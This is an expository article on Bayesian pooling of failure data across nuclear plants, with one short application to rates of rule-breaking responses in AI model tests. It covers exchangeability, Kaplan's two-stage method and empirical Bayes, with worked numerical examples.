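# Two-stage and hierarchical Bayes for pooling failure data across nuclear plants and AI models

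## Failure rates, exposure and exchangeable units

Pooling failure data means using the records of many similar units, such as nuclear plants, clinical trials or AI models, to estimate how often each one fails. It is needed because the equipment that matters most to safety seldom fails. A plant can run a pump for years without a breakdown, and an analyst who has only that plant's record can do little more than put an upper limit on the failure rate. With records from thirty plants, the analyst can also see how much the rate varies between plants and use that spread as a starting point for estimating the rate at any one of them. Nuclear risk analysts took up this idea around 1980, and since 2024 researchers have been fitting the same family of statistical models to tests of AI systems. How far the results can be trusted depends on what pooling assumes about the units, which is mostly that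 they are exchangeable.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts use accident scenarios and the failure rates of the parts involved to estimate how often accidents will happen. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Kaplan and Garrick gave the field a working definition of risk in 1981 as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses PRA at three levels. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a Level 1 assessment estimates the core damage frequency, which is how often accidents would damage the reactor core. Level 2 starts from those accidents and estimates how often they would release radioactivity.

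The work begins with initiating events, such as the NRC's example of a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the core. Analysts estimate how often each event occurs and then ask what else would have to fail to damage the core. Suppose (all numbers invented) that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, that either of two backup pumps can save the core, and that each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, which in practice they often do not, this scenario damages the core 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in ten million years. If each pump actually fails three times in 100 attempts, the damage is nine times as frequent. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the pumps fail, which the plant's own staff may have had almost no chance to observe.

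Siu, Stutzke and colleagues at the NRC (2016) acknowledge that real accidents, including the one at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, raise natural questions about the need for PRA, which they describe as essentially a systems-modelling approach. Counting accidents instead would not show an engineer which pump to replace. Pump starts also provide far more data than reactor accidents, even if any single plant has few failed starts.

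### Updating a rate and a probability

Take a pump that runs continuously and breaks down at a constant average rate λ per year, each breakdown independent of the last. Over an exposure of T years one expects λT failures, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = (λT)^k e^(−λT) / k!

The analyst does not know λ. Bayesian statistics handles this by putting a probability distribution on λ before looking at the pump's record (the prior) and multiplying it by the probability of the record to get an updated distribution (the posterior). A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ). Its mean is α/β and its variance α/β². Multiplying by the Poisson probability just adds k to one exponent and T to the other, so the update takes one line:

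Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + k, β + T), with mean (α + k)/(β + T).

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of α failures in β years. If an analyst starts from Gamma(1, 10) and then sees no failures in 10 years, the mean failure rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 a year.

Standby equipment calls for a different count, since what matters is whether it works when called upon. Exposure is then the number of demands n, each demand fails with probability p, and the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The matching prior is the beta distribution, with mean a/(a + b):

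Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n).

A prior is conjugate when, as here, the posterior belongs to the same family. Slides from IAPSAM, an international association for probabilistic safety assessment, present conjugate priors as one of the two usual choices in risk and reliability work. They offer two candidates for the probability that a component fails to start: Beta(0.5, 0.5), which carries very little information, and Beta(10, 55), which carries a lot. The choice matters when there is little data. After 20 starts without a failure, the first prior gives a posterior mean of 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the second gives 10/85, or 11.8%, about five times as high.

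According to the same slides, the prior should represent knowledge about the parameter that is independent of the data collected to estimate it. The experience of other plants is an obvious place to look for such knowledge.

### Separate rates, one common rate and partial pooling

Five invented plants run the same type of pump and have together logged 12 failures in 100 pump-years. For the last column, suppose the analyst already knows the population variability distribution, which describes how the true failure rate varies across plants of this kind. It is Gamma(1.2, 10), with a mean of 0.12 failures a year and a standard deviation of 0.11.

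| Plant | Failures | Pump-years | Separate estimate | Common rate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| E | 8 | 40 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.184 |

Separate estimates (no pooling) divide each plant's failures by its own exposure. Plant A had no failures in four years, so its estimated rate is zero, and a PRA that uses this estimate assigns zero probability to every scenario that requires the pump to fail. Four years without a failure is too little evidence for that, because a pump with a true rate of 0.75 failures a year would have about a one in twenty chance of the same record.

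A single common rate (complete pooling) solves that problem by treating the five plants as one large plant. But it also assigns the rate of 0.12 to plant B, which had no failures. At that rate, plant B would be expected to have 3.6 failures, and the chance of it having none is under 3%. This is decent evidence that plant B has a better pump or better maintenance, and complete pooling discards it.

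Partial pooling uses the population distribution as the prior for each plant and applies the gamma update. For plant D that gives (1.2 + 2)/(10 + 6) = 0.200. The result is a weighted average of the plant's own rate and the population mean, with weight T/(T + β) on the plant's own rate. That weight is 0.375 for plant D, with 6 pump-years, and 0.8 for plant E, with 40. Plants A and B both had no failures, yet A's estimate is nearly three times B's, because A's four years without a failure are much weaker evidence of a low rate than B's thirty. Plant D looked clearly the worst of the five on separate estimates, but with partial pooling it is almost level with E.

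*The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) derives the same kind of movement towards the mean (shrinkage) for normally distributed measurements on several groups. Each group's estimate is again a weighted average, and the weight on the group's own mean grows with the size of the group and the variance between groups. In the gamma case, β reflects the variation between plants, since it equals the population mean divided by the population variance. Each plant's estimate is close to the common rate when the plants are nearly alike and β is very large, and close to the plant's own rate when they differ widely and β is near zero. The other two treatments are thus extreme cases of partial pooling, and an analyst who picks one of them implicitly makes a strong claim about how much plants vary.

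The example unrealistically assumes that the hyperparameters α and β are already known. In practice, analysts have to learn them from plant records too, as in Kaplan's two-stage procedure, which uses a grid of candidate values.

### Variation between plants and ignorance of one plant

The Gamma(1.2, 10) curve in that calculation represented both the real variation in failure rates among pumps in a fleet and an analyst's uncertainty about one plant before seeing any of its data. The two are easy to confuse, and they coincide if all the analyst knows about a new plant is that it belongs to the fleet.

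Uncertainty about a plant's failure rate and variation in rates across the fleet start to differ as soon as the plant starts to run. If plant E had logged 800 failures in 4,000 pump-years instead of 8 in 40, the standard deviation of its posterior would fall from 0.061 to 0.007, and the analyst would know its rate almost exactly. The fleet would still be as varied as before, because more data from plant E does not make plants B and D more alike.

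Data from more plants give a more precise estimate of the fleet's mean and spread, but they do not make the spread smaller. An analyst who forgets this can badly overstate what is known about a new plant. Complete pooling gives the common rate of 0.12 a standard error of about 0.035 (the square root of 12, divided by 100), which is a reasonable measure of uncertainty about the average over those 100 pump-years. For a sixth plant with no record, the uncertainty is more than three times as wide, because it includes the spread of the whole fleet, 0.11, plus any remaining doubt about the hyperparameters.

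### What exchangeability means

The justification for treating the plants' rates as draws from one distribution is a judgement of symmetry. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, call a set of units exchangeable in some quantity if the joint probability distribution of that quantity stays the same under any permutation of the units. For failure rates, this means that swapping the labels "plant A" and "plant D" before seeing any counts would not change any probability the analyst assigns to the five rates. Exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows, so two analysts with different knowledge can properly disagree about it.

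Exchangeable units need not be identical or independent. The five plants can have different failure rates, as long as the analyst has no prior reason to expect the high rates at particular plants. *de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis* (2021) gives an example of exchangeability without independence. A square is cut into two triangles, one triangle is chosen with equal probability, and points are scattered uniformly inside it. Each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square, and the points are exchangeable because their order doesn't matter. But once you have seen one point, you know which triangle holds all the others. Pooling relies on this kind of dependence, because if the analyst treated the plants' rates as independent, plant B's record would be useless for judging plant A.

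Bruno de Finetti published the central result in 1931, for sequences with two possible outcomes such as fail and work. If you judge a sequence exchangeable, however far it is extended, your beliefs are the same as if the outcomes were independent draws from one unknown distribution. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments, as if somebody had picked a coin of unknown bias and you were watching the tosses. Bernardo gives the general version for real-valued quantities, which allows the theorem to be used twice. It is first applied to exchangeable demands on one pump, which gives an unknown failure probability for that pump. It is then applied to exchangeable pumps, which gives the unknown distribution those probabilities come from, called the population variability distribution.

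De Finetti's theorem holds for infinite exchangeable sequences but fails for finite ones, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* states. If both balls are drawn from an urn containing one red and one black, the draws are exchangeable, since red-black and black-red are equally likely, but no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws could guarantee that the colours differ. Every real fleet is finite, so to use the theorem an analyst must be willing to treat the existing plants as the first few of a longer run of the same kind. That is harder when the next plant will be of a new design.

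A second limit, which Bernardo stresses, is that de Finetti's theorem is an existence theorem that generally does not specify the model and never specifies the prior. It implies that a population distribution exists but gives no reason to think it is a gamma distribution. The shape has to be assumed, and so does the hyperprior, the prior distribution that a full Bayesian analysis places on the hyperparameters.

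### Known differences between units

Plain exchangeability is not a reasonable assumption when the analyst knows something relevant to the rates. In Bernardo's example, doctors measure the response to a drug in men and women of several ethnic groups at several doses. One would hesitate to treat all the measurements as exchangeable, but it would often be reasonable to treat those with the same dose, sex and ethnic group that way. Lindley and Novick define this weaker condition as exchangeability in one quantity given another.

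If we learn that plants A, B and C drive their pumps with electric motors, while the other two of the five, D and E, use steam turbines, plant A's partially pooled estimate of 0.086 failures per pump-year looks too high. The motor-driven pumps have failed twice in 54 pump-years (0.037 a year) and the turbine-driven ones ten times in 46 (0.217), so including the turbine plants raised A's estimate. Splitting the group fixes this, but the analyst must then estimate one population from three plants and another from two. With enough known features, every plant ends up in its own group and there is nothing left to pool. Alternatively, the analyst can let the mean rate depend on the known features and assume exchangeability only for the remaining variation. Bernardo and Smith discuss such structures as forms of partial exchangeability in *Bayesian Theory*.

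Ignoring a known difference between units can lead to the wrong decision as well as a blurred estimate. In Lindley and Novick's medical data, 50% of treated patients recover compared with 40% of untreated ones, yet within each sex the untreated do better by ten percentage points. The doctors had mostly treated men, who recover more often with or without treatment. A new patient is exchangeable only with patients of the same sex, so the combined figures favor the wrong choice. The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion if the "treatments" are two varieties of a crop and the "sexes" are tall and short plants. Lindley and Novick would then use the combined figures and plant the variety with the better overall yield. Choosing which differences to condition on therefore requires knowledge of how the units came to be as they are, which a table of counts does not provide.

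Exchangeability is easier to justify when the analyst knows little about the units. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, which set out the same kind of model for farms, quote the textbook by Gelman and colleagues as saying that "ignorance implies exchangeability". Pooling is therefore coherent for an analyst who has never asked how the pumps differ, but the estimate for an unusual plant may still be poor.

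When the unit is an AI model, exposure is the number of test prompts and a failure is a response that breaks a stated rule, such as giving instructions for a crime. The beta-binomial update applies unchanged, and records with no failures remain hard to interpret: a model that fails on 1% of prompts still has about a one in twenty chance of passing a test of 300 prompts without a failure. The analyst now needs exchangeability among the prompts as well as among the models. The prompts are not exchangeable if many are rewordings of the same few requests, because the analyst then knows which ones belong together. Model labels are usually informative too, since a model's name usually identifies its developer and often its predecessor, so any case for pooling will probably have to rest on exchangeability conditional on such features.

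## Kaplan's two-stage method for nuclear plants, 1975 to 1983

The partial-pooling estimates for plants A to E took the population distribution as given. In the late 1970s, an analyst could take such a distribution for a pump or a diesel generator from a published table of generic failure rates. The best-known table came from the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's assessment of accident risk at commercial reactors. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the study team collected failure rates for each type of component from military, NASA, industrial and nuclear sources and plotted them. People with experience of reliability work and plant operation then decided how much weight to give each source and drew a range that covered about 90% of the points.

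The team treated the two ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. A lognormal suits quantities that vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and two percentiles are enough to determine it. For a diesel generator's failure to start, the range was one failure in 100 demands to one in 10, which gives a median of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.70 on the natural-log scale.

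The study team wanted these ranges to cover variation between plants, since its results were meant to apply to a population of 100 reactors, but it measured very little of that variation. Its statistics on nuclear components came from 17 plants in a single year, 1972. The team kept 303 of about 700 reported failures and anomalies, and for each type of component it divided total failures by total exposure across all 17 plants. This is complete pooling, so the resulting rates carry no information about how plants differ. The team reported that the variation it could observe between plants was "not inconsistent" with the ranges, but this is a weak check because most of the ranges were one to two orders of magnitude wide. Their width mainly reflected differences between sources, and failure rates for Navy pumps and reactor pumps can differ for reasons unrelated to differences between reactors.

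The next step was to combine such a range with a plant's own record. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, derived generic distributions from the literature, used them as priors and updated them with data from the plant under study. This method applies Bayes' theorem once, and it does not adjust the width of the prior to the variation observed between plants. The prior would be just as wide whether thirty other plants had nearly the same diesel failure rate or rates that differed a hundredfold.

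### The procedure

Stan Kaplan, of the consultancy Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, closed the gap by first applying Bayes' theorem to the other plants' records. *On a "Two-Stage" Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experimental Data* (Kaplan, 1983) describes a first use of the theorem that produces a generic prior and a second that specializes it to one machine or system. In the notation used here, plant 0 is the plant of interest, plants 1 to n are the others, and plant i has kᵢ failures in an exposure of Tᵢ. The calculation has five steps.

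1. Choose a family for the population variability distribution. Kaplan used the lognormal, whose density is

 p(λ | μ, σ) = exp(−(ln λ − μ)² / 2σ²) / (λσ√(2π))

 The median rate is e^μ, and σ measures how widely plants differ.

2. Lay a grid over μ and σ. Each grid point j is one candidate population. Give it a starting weight hⱼ, which can be the same for every point, and replace its smooth curve by probabilities pⱼ(λᵣ) at a list of possible rates λᵣ.

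3. Weight each candidate by how well it predicts the other plants' counts:

 wⱼ ∝ hⱼ × ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [ Σᵣ pⱼ(λᵣ) P(kᵢ | λᵣ, Tᵢ) ]

P is the Poisson probability. The sum in brackets is the probability of plant i's record if candidate j is the true population and plant i's position in that population is unknown.

4. Average the candidates with those weights to get the generic prior, g(λᵣ) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(λᵣ).

5. Update with plant 0's own record: P(λᵣ | all data) ∝ g(λᵣ) P(k₀ | λᵣ, T₀).

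The starting weights hⱼ are the hyperprior. The average in step 4 is generally no longer lognormal. It is wider than a typical candidate because it includes the analyst's uncertainty about which candidate is right. It is now called the predictive distribution for a new unit.

### Three plants on a four-point grid

This example uses three of the five invented plants. Plant D, the plant of interest, had 2 failures in 6 pump-years. Plant B had none in 30, and plant E had 8 in 40. The grid has two medians (0.03 and 0.09 failures a year) and two values of σ (0.55 and 1.10), which makes four candidate populations with equal starting weights. The possible rates run from 0.01 to 0.81 a year, each three times the one before. Because these rates are evenly spaced on a log scale, each candidate's probabilities are proportional to exp(−(ln λ − μ)²/2σ²) and add up to one. The last three rows give the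 Poisson probability of each plant's record at each rate.

| | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, narrow (median 0.03, σ 0.55) | 0.106 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Low, wide (median 0.03, σ 1.10) | 0.257 | 0.424 | 0.257 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| High, narrow (median 0.09, σ 0.55) | 0.0003 | 0.106 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.0003 |
| High, wide (median 0.09, σ 1.10) | 0.054 | 0.244 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
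| Plant B: 0 in 30 | 0.741 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Plant E: 8 in 40 | 0.000 | 0.00003 | 0.0191 | 0.0936 | 0.000 |
| Plant D: 2 in 6 | 0.0017 | 0.0135 | 0.0850 | 0.260 | 0.0915 |

The method measures how well a candidate predicts plant B by multiplying the candidate's row by plant B's row, rate by rate, and adding the products. For the high, wide candidate, that gives 0.054 × 0.741 + 0.244 × 0.407 + 0.403 × 0.067 plus two negligible terms, or about 0.167. Multiplying each candidate's results for plants B and E gives the weights (calculated here from unrounded figures).

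| Candidate | Chance of B's record | Chance of E's record | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, narrow | 0.406 | 0.00209 | 0.00085 | 0.069 |
| Low, wide | 0.380 | 0.0103 | 0.00391 | 0.319 |
| High, narrow | 0.0964 | 0.0250 | 0.00241 | 0.196 |
| High, wide | 0.167 | 0.0306 | 0.00510 | 0.416 |

Of the four populations, the low, narrow one predicts plant B's record best, but it makes plant E's eight failures very unlikely and gets only 7% of the weight. The high, wide population does best overall because it is wide enough to include failure rates like both plants'. The only judgment needed about how much plants vary was the choice of grid; the estimate came mostly from the two records.

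Step 4 averages each column of candidate probabilities. At a rate of 0.27, for instance, the generic prior is 0.319 × 0.057 + 0.196 × 0.106 + 0.416 × 0.244 plus a negligible first term, or 0.141. Step 5 multiplies this by plant D's 0.260 and divides by 0.0781, the sum of the same product over all five rates.

| | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.81 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prior | 0.112 | 0.312 | 0.411 | 0.141 | 0.024 | 0.105 |
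| Posterior for plant D | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.447 | 0.468 | 0.028 | 0.191 |

Plant D's own record gives an estimate of 0.333 failures a year, and the generic prior has a mean of 0.105. The posterior mean of 0.191 lies between the two and is close to the 0.200 obtained for plant D by assuming a Gamma(1.2, 10) population.

With only two other plants, the weights are still spread over three candidates, so different starting weights would have changed the answer noticeably. Longer records at plants B and E would not fully solve this, because even knowing both rates exactly would give only a small sample of the population. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003), a review from Delft University of Technology, makes the same point about fleets of around ten plants, where the hyperprior's influence never becomes negligible.

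A long record at the plant of interest makes the other plants irrelevant to its estimate. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003) worked through a case in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, with a four-bar histogram in place of the lognormal. Their plant of interest had no failures, while four others had failed 5 to 25 times per 1,000 hours. After 100 hours without a failure, including the other plants raised the mean estimate of its failure rate from 4.08 to 4.83 per 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, including them raised the estimate only from 1.10 to 1.16, and after 10,000 hours both estimates were 0.123.

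### Sums in place of integrals

With continuous distributions, step 3 needs an integral over the failure rate for every plant, inside a double integral over μ and σ. The inner integral has an exact formula for a gamma population but not for a lognormal, which was the shape the Reactor Safety Study had used for its ranges. Kelly and Atwood (2008) explain in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* that Kaplan's approach makes the distributions discrete, so the integration becomes addition. A grid of 20 medians by 20 widths, with 50 possible rates and 30 plants, takes 600,000 multiplications, which is tedious by hand but simple to program.

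Most analysts could instead use a single best-fitting population distribution, usually a gamma fitted by maximum likelihood, but the result then left out uncertainty about the fit. According to Kelly and Atwood, most analyses up to 2008 used one of these two methods. Risk assessments for a number of American utilities used Kaplan's method. General-purpose software that handles the continuous version by random sampling became common only later.

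The grid's range and spacing are both assumptions. A population outside the range gets no weight, whatever the data show. The grid in the worked example has no points between 0.09 and 0.27 failures a year, where plant D's rate probably lies. An analyst can test both assumptions by widening the grid and adding points until the result stops changing.

### What makes the answer a valid posterior

Two years before Kaplan's paper, the statisticians Deely and Lindley set out the general idea in "Bayes Empirical Bayes" (1981). Empirical Bayes methods estimated a prior from data on earlier, similar cases, then treated it as known. Deely and Lindley instead gave the prior's unknown parameters a distribution of their own and averaged over it. Kaplan did this numerically on a grid, for Poisson counts and a lognormal population. Kelly and Atwood call the two-stage approach a "first cousin" of modern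 hierarchical Bayes. This seems to understate the similarity, since the two give the same posterior when the grid is fine and the first stage leaves out the plant of interest.

They do so under two conditional independence assumptions, which Bunea, Charitos and colleagues label CI.1 and CI.2. Here θ denotes the hyperparameters μ and σ.

- CI.1: given θ, plant i's failure rate is independent of the other plants' rates and counts.
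- CI.2: given plant i's failure rate, its count is independent of θ and of the other plants' rates and counts.

Together they let the analyst split the joint distribution of everything in the problem into simple factors:

P(θ, λ₀…λₙ, k₀…kₙ) = P(θ) ∏ᵢ₌₀ⁿ P(λᵢ | θ) P(kᵢ | λᵢ)

To get the posterior for λ₀, fix the counts at their observed values and integrate out everything else, which means θ and the other plants' rates. Each of those rates appears in only two factors, so the integral breaks into one piece per plant:

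P(λ₀ | k₀…kₙ) ∝ P(k₀ | λ₀) ∫ P(λ₀ | θ) P(θ) ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [ ∫ P(kᵢ | λᵢ) P(λᵢ | θ) dλᵢ ] dθ

The term in square brackets is step 3, the integral over θ is step 4 and the factor in front is step 5. Bunea and colleagues add that anyone who arrives at a different general form must have departed from CI.1 or CI.2. Data from other plants affect the result only through θ. If the analyst knew the population distribution exactly, data from plants B and E would add no information about plant D.

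CI.1 is close to what exchangeability already provides through de Finetti's theorem. CI.1 fails when some plants resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. If plants B and E were two reactors on one site with a shared maintenance crew, even an analyst who knew the population distribution perfectly would learn something about E from B. CI.2 fails when one cause, such as a bad batch of bearings, produces failures at several plants at once. In either case, an analyst who uses the product in step 3 counts related records as separate evidence and will be too sure of the population distribution.

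### Using each count once

In the posterior formula, the product over plants starts at i = 1 because plant 0's count already appears in the factor P(k₀ | λ₀). Using that count in the first stage as well, and then updating as before, would be a mistake. In the example, using plant D's two failures to help choose the weights raises the generic prior's mean from 0.105 to 0.123. Updating that prior with the same two failures gives plant D a mean of 0.200 instead of 0.191. The error is small here, but it always moves the estimate towards the plant's own record. It tends to be largest in small groups, where each plant provides a large share of the evidence about the population.

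The prior with the mean of 0.123 is still the right starting point for a fourth plant with no record, because none of the three counts will enter that plant's estimate again. An analyst can also use the weights from all three plants to estimate plant D's rate, if each candidate population is updated separately with D's record before averaging. This gives 0.191 again, because each separate update divides by that candidate's probability of D's record, which cancels the extra factor in the weights.

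Simpler empirical Bayes methods generally do use the count twice. Bunea and colleagues make this criticism of a method by Vaurio (1987), which fits a gamma prior to the mean and variance of all the plants' rates, including the plant of interest. In their example, five plants each had 5 failures in 10,000 hours and a sixth had none. Vaurio's method put the sixth plant's rate at 0.058 per 1,000 hours, while Bunea and colleagues' two-stage model put it at 0.130. They suggest that using the count twice may contribute to the lower figure. The two methods also assume different population shapes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from double use.

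### Germany's ZEDB and failure rates that change

By 2005, two-stage models were standard practice in plant databases such as Germany's ZEDB and Sweden's T-Book (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005). *ZEDB Data Base* (Becker, Camarinopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes the German database, which holds records up to the end of 2013 on about 18,200 components from 19 plants in Germany and one each in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Users first select a population by technical features, such as valve type, and by failure mode. Conditioning on these known differences makes exchangeability more plausible. ZEDB uses the records of all the plants to estimate a generic value. For a plant-specific value, it builds the prior from the other plants' records and then adds that plant's own data. The recommended population distribution is Kaplan's lognormal.

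Becker and colleagues give the example of generator transformers that stop transmitting power. The plants recorded nine such failures in 4.83 million hours. The table compares estimates of failures per million hours from an analysis that assumes one common rate with those from the two-stage method.

| | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common rate | 1.05 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 3.12 |
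| Two-stage | 0.34 | 1.45 | 2.17 | 5.74 |

The means differ by only 10%, but the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th rises from 3 to 17. Becker and colleagues consider the wider range more realistic, partly because two of the 15 plants fall outside the common-rate range when they would expect one at most. This is weak evidence, because even a range designed to hold 90% of plants would miss one or two of 15 by chance, and the plants averaged less than one failure each. A better reason to prefer the wider range is that nine failures are too few to rule out large differences between plants, which the common-rate analysis assumes do not exist.

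In about a quarter of ZEDB's component populations, no plant had recorded any failures; for transformer populations, the share was 85%. When no failures have been recorded, the first stage can do little more than limit how high the failure rates might be, and the hyperprior largely determines the rest. Becker and colleagues recommend that analysts re-evaluate these populations with priors from other data sources, since ZEDB will receive no more data.

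All of these calculations also assume that each component's failure rate is constant, so that thirty years of one pump are worth the same as ten years of three. Cunha (2025), in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data*, a doctoral thesis at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, drops this assumption for oil and gas equipment. The failure rate at age t becomes

h(t) = (β/α)(t/α)^(β−1)

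which rises with age if β is above 1, falls if β is below 1 and is constant if β equals 1. The model assumes that a repair returns the equipment to its condition just before the failure, with all its wear, which is often closer to the truth offshore than "good as new". The population distribution now has to describe how both α and β vary, and Cunha gives each an independent gamma distribution.

The first stage of Cunha's method uses failure counts from OREDA, a database shared by oil and gas companies, and the second uses the failure times of the machine under study. Cunha credits Kaplan with the two-stage idea. But Kaplan averaged over a grid of hyperparameters, whereas Cunha's first stage picks the single best-fitting set and so again leaves out uncertainty about the population. The method performed well overall in tests on simulated data, although its estimates of the prior varied somewhat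 from run to run. Cunha then applied it to booster pumps and built it into a web application for reliability analysts.

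## Estimating the population distribution by maximum likelihood, from 1983

Kaplan's procedure averages over every candidate population on its grid, whereas parametric empirical Bayes uses only the one that best fits the pooled records and treats it as known. With a gamma population, the calculation needs only one formula and a search over the distribution's two parameters. According to Kelly and Atwood, analysts working for the NRC have used the approach widely.

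### The likelihood of a plant's record

Suppose plant i's failure rate comes from a Gamma(α, β) population and the plant then has kᵢ failures in Tᵢ years. Nobody observes the rate itself, so the analyst averages the Poisson probability of the count over all the rates the plant might have:

P(kᵢ | α, β) = ∫ P(kᵢ | λ) p(λ | α, β) dλ = [Γ(α + kᵢ) / (Γ(α) kᵢ!)] × (β/(β + Tᵢ))^α × (Tᵢ/(β + Tᵢ))^kᵢ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The result is a negative binomial distribution, which replaces the sum in the bracketed term of Kaplan's third step with an exact formula. Its mean is αTᵢ/β, the same as for a Poisson count at the population's average rate, but its variance is larger by a factor of 1 + Tᵢ/β because failure rates differ between plants. The analyst learns about β from this extra scatter.

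If the plants' records are independent given α and β, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these terms:

L(α, β) = ∏ᵢ P(kᵢ | α, β)

A computer searches for the pair (α̂, β̂) that makes L as large as possible. Gamma(α̂, β̂) then serves as the prior for every plant, and the gamma update gives the same kind of weighted average as for plants A to E:

(α̂ + kᵢ)/(β̂ + Tᵢ) = (1 − Bᵢ)(kᵢ/Tᵢ) + Bᵢ(α̂/β̂), where Bᵢ = β̂/(β̂ + Tᵢ)

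The weight on the population mean, Bᵢ, is called the shrinking factor. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to β is zero, so the plants' shrunken estimates average exactly α̂/β̂. This equality can be used to check the search. For failures on demand, the same steps with a beta population give a beta-binomial likelihood.

### Twenty-three records of lost offsite power

A nuclear plant that loses its connection to the electrical grid has to run its safety systems on its own generators, so the frequency of such losses is an important input to a PRA. Kelly and Atwood analyse records from 23 sources, taken from an NRC study covering 1980 to 1996. The records contain 29 events in 332 years. Eight sources had no events and one had five.

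The likelihood is highest at α̂ = 2.1 and β̂ = 23 years. The fitted population has a mean of 0.09 events a year, and 90% of its rates lie between about 0.02 and 0.20. A full hierarchical analysis of the same data gives the same mean and interval. The table shows the shrinkage formula applied to five of the sources.

| Events | Years | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
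| 5 | 21.5 | 0.233 | 0.48 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 10.89 | 0.275 | 0.32 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 3.944 | 0.254 | 0.15 | 0.115 |
| 0 | 10.075 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 26.32 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.043 |

Four sources have higher observed rates than the source with five events. After pooling, that source has the highest estimated rate of all 23, because five events in 21.5 years are stronger evidence of a high rate than three events in 11 years or one event in four years.

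The raw rates run from zero to 0.275, but most of that spread is due to chance. The best-fitting gamma distribution makes the 23 records only about 3.5 times as probable as a single common rate of 0.087 does. Kelly and Atwood also conclude that there is little variation between these sources.

### Morris's theory and its limits

The name "empirical Bayes" comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins, whose work in the 1950s assumed nothing about the shape of the population and so needed a great many units. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, set out the version for moderate numbers of units, in which the analyst assumes a family of distributions and estimates only its parameters. In his main case, the measurements are normally distributed with known variances Vᵢ, the population is normal with variance A, and the shrinking factor is Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + A). The gamma formula has the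 same structure, with Vᵢ replaced by the variance of plant i's observed rate, which is the population mean divided by Tᵢ.

An older formula, the James–Stein estimator of 1961, is the special case in which all the measurements have equal variance. James and Stein proved that, whatever the true values are, it has a smaller expected total squared error than the separate estimates if there are enough units (at least four when shrinking towards the overall mean). This guarantee covers only the total, so the James–Stein estimate for any single unit can be worse than the estimate from that unit's own record.

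Morris illustrates the gain with 18 baseball players, predicting each one's batting average for the season from his first 45 times at bat. The fitted shrinking factor was 0.675, so the estimate for a player who had started at .400 moved to about .310, two-thirds of the way to the group's average of .266. The 95% intervals from the separate estimates contained 17 of the 18 season averages. Morris's intervals contained all 18 and were 37% shorter.

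Morris also reports a theorem that reduces the concern about choosing a gamma. If the true population has the assumed mean and variance but another shape, the gamma-based estimates have the same average squared error as they would for a gamma population. The theorem does not cover the intervals or errors in the assumed mean and variance. Having to estimate the population also adds error, which Efron (2019) measured in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* using a simulation with 1,500 units. The separate estimates had an average squared error of 1. Knowing the true population reduced it to 0.563, and estimating the population from the data gave 0.571. With only 150 units, the last figure would rise to about 0.64. Efron fitted a flexible curve, and estimating a two-parameter gamma should add less error if its shape is roughly right.

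The analyst must still decide which units belong together. Morris warns that adding a new product's success rate to the 18 batting averages, or even the batting average of a pitcher (pitchers are usually weak hitters), would probably harm the estimates for both groups. Efron agrees for anyone who cares about a particular unit, but notes that an insurer who only wants a low total error could still gain from pooling traffic accidents with flood claims. A PRA for one plant is the first case, because better estimates for other plants do not make up for extra error in its own pump failure rate.

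### From valve leaks to the NRC's software

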